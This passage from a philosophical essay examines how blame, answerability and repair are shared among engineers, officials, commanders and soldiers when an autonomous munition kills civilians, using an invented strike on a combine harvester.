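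In Miller's account, only individuals are responsible, and some can be more responsible than others. If the man had been digging a ditch, for example, the commander might deserve a heavier penalty than the operator. This differs from blaming an organisation as if it were a person, and from placing accountability at the level of the military unit, as Hepworth and colleagues do.

Miller applies the theory to weapons that attack on their own while a person can override them. In the easiest cases, the operator has the time and information to judge every target. In a mass attack by enemy aircraft, the operator may only be able to halt the whole engagement, not judge each shot. The hardest case is a single fast attacker near civilians, where the operator can press the override but has no time to judge reliably. Miller regards using the weapon there as a moral dilemma that could be resolved either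 way. He holds the commanders who jointly decided to use it responsible for the result, so the operator does not take the blame as in Elish's crumple zone.

Miller doesn't think this makes every weapon acceptable. He assumes that weapons nobody can override should be prohibited, and finds it hard to see why anyone would build one when they could build a version with an override, though the risk of jamming is the obvious military reason. So he would object to launching the munition in the bus case, and afterwards would hold responsible the people who knew it was unpredictable and used it anyway.

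The theory fits a drone crew better than a supply chain. Taddeo and Blanchard object to collective accounts in general because the people who design, build and deploy AI are scattered and may not know what they are collectively doing. A programmer who wrote image-recognition code hardly shares an aim with the officer who launches a munition three years later. Miller assigns a share of responsibility to designers and manufacturers who knew the risks, but they are then responsible for passing on a danger, which is a looser connection to the officer than acting jointly.

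When many people each have a small share of responsibility for a death, the shares need not add up to full responsibility. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman uses the term "pie fallacy" for the assumption that they must. How responsible one person is depends on what that person did, knew and could have done, and there is no fixed quantity to divide. If two officers must both sign an order for a massacre, and both sign it gladly, each is fully to blame. By the same reasoning, six slightly careless people may each be only slightly to blame without any blame having gone missing.

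This also makes sense of a German military saying that responsibility is indivisible. Benedikt Bussmann, an ethicist who has moved to the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall, quotes it in *KI im Krieg*, an interview with the Austrian magazine *trend*. He places responsibility with whoever sent the system out knowing that they could not fully control it, and also wants to spell out what everyone else was responsible for. Those two demands would conflict if responsibility were a fixed amount to be divided among people.

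Small shares of responsibility are still a worry, because an organisation can arrange for them. An army could divide targeting into so many steps that nobody does anything very wrong. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called the difficulty of finding a responsible person in a large organisation the problem of "many hands". Yet whoever divides the work that way, or sees the result and leaves it alone, has a great deal of control over the arrangement and deserves blame for it. Miller proposes redesigning the jobs. If one officer must make sure that somebody has checked a recent photograph of every target, a missing photograph is that officer's failure. The officer can then be blamed for a lapse that would otherwise have been spread thinly across many people, provided that the officer has the staff and authority to do the job.

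### Answering for a death, deserving blame and owing repair

Miller warns against treating "responsible", "blameworthy" and "liable" as the same thing, but much of the dispute about the responsibility gap does this. A bereaved family might want at least three things, and they require different amounts of control.

The family may want someone to answer for the death by telling them what happened and why. A person only needs to have taken part in the decision to do this. The commander in the bus case can explain why the army attacked there, what the scout saw and what the known risk was, even if none of it was wrong.

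They may want someone to deserve blame. Deserving blame does require fault, and therefore enough control and foresight to have acted better. The numbered argument is only about blame.

They may also want repair, which can mean money, medical care, an apology or a change in how the army works. People can owe repair without being at fault, and a state can owe it on behalf of everyone involved.

Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would try to persuade him that he isn't to blame, but would think less of him if he agreed at once and drove on. He has a relation to the death that a bystander doesn't. Filler says something similar about military leaders, who often have only harmful options and are left with a "moral residue" whichever they choose. Filler also separates traceability from accountability. A log can show that an officer pressed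 the button at 02:14, but the officer hasn't yet answered to anyone for it.

If this is right, partial control threatens blame far more than it threatens answering or repair. People with partial control can give relatives much of the explanation that Sparrow thought they were owed, but perhaps not all of it. A commander can explain the decision to launch, but if the software is opaque, nobody may be able to explain why the munition mistook this bus for an armoured vehicle.

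### One strike from start to finish

The following strike is invented and extends Wood's example of the tank and the bulldozer. A defence ministry buys an anti-tank munition that recognises targets by radar, engine noise and vibration. In tests, it mistook three in ten combine harvesters for tanks. The manufacturer's engineers reported this, and the training manual contains a warning. The ministry could have bought a version with a camera and a data link, but an official chose the cheaper one.

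In late summer a commander expects enemy tanks to cross twenty square kilometres of farmland overnight. Knowing about the harvesters, the commander sets the launch for two in the morning, limits the search to thirty minutes, and puts the chance that any harvester will be out at 5%. That makes the risk of hitting one

0.05 × 0.3 = 1.5%

At the same briefing, a weather officer forecasts heavy rain from six o'clock. Anyone who knew farming would have realised that people might work through the night to bring in the grain first. Had somebody put the chance at 60%, the risk would have been

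0.6 × 0.3 = 18%

Nobody makes the connection, and a soldier launches the munition on the commander's order. The tanks take another road, and the munition dives on a harvester and kills the couple inside it.

| Person | What they controlled | What they could foresee | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | How well the munition told machines apart | That it would hit a harvester somewhere, some day | Little or none, since they reported the fault |
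| Procurement official | Whether it had a camera and a data link | The same, over many launches | Some, depending on how good the reasons were |
| Commander | Whether, where and when to launch it | Farmers at work before the rain, if anyone had asked | The most, but less than a reckless officer |
| Weather officer | What the forecast said | The rain, but probably not the harvest | None |
| Soldier | Whether to obey the order | Almost nothing | None |

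The commander knew the munition's weakness and took a sensible precaution against it, but failed to ask one question that could easily have been answered. This was ordinary, forgivable negligence. Wood would say that the commander had meaningful control throughout, and that seems right here, because the mistake was in the limits and not in any unexpected behaviour by the munition. On Simpson and Müller's account, if the authorities had set the tolerance at 2%, the commander unknowingly used the munition outside it. Himmelreich's comparison with a human gunner also applies. A gunner with a night sight would probably have recognised a harvester with its headlights on, and would deserve serious blame for firing at it. The commander deserves less blame than that, so less blame falls on anyone for the killing than if a person had pulled the trigger.

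The official is harder to judge. Someone at the ministry could not have foreseen any particular death, but could have foreseen a few deaths like these over hundreds of launches. A camera might well have prevented this one. The decision has some justification if the official saved the money to buy ambulances, but none if the official never read the test report.

The soldier's name is on the launch record, so an army looking for someone to blame would start there. But the soldier should tell investigators what happened and has nothing else to answer for. The army owes the couple's relatives an explanation and compensation, whatever it decides about the individuals. It also owes them a change in its procedures, which could be as simple as adding a question about the harvest to the planning form.

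Suppose instead that the forecast had been dry, that the couple were out only because their harvester had broken down that afternoon, and that jamming in the area was so heavy that a data link would have been useless. The commander's estimate of 5% would then have been reasonable, and the official's decision would have made no difference. Nobody would deserve blame for these two deaths, and the relatives would be in much the same position as if a stray shell had killed the couple. An investigator might be able to attribute a stray shell to a gust of wind or a worn barrel, but the engineers might be unable to explain why the munition classified this harvester as a tank when it had correctly ignored seven in ten in tests.
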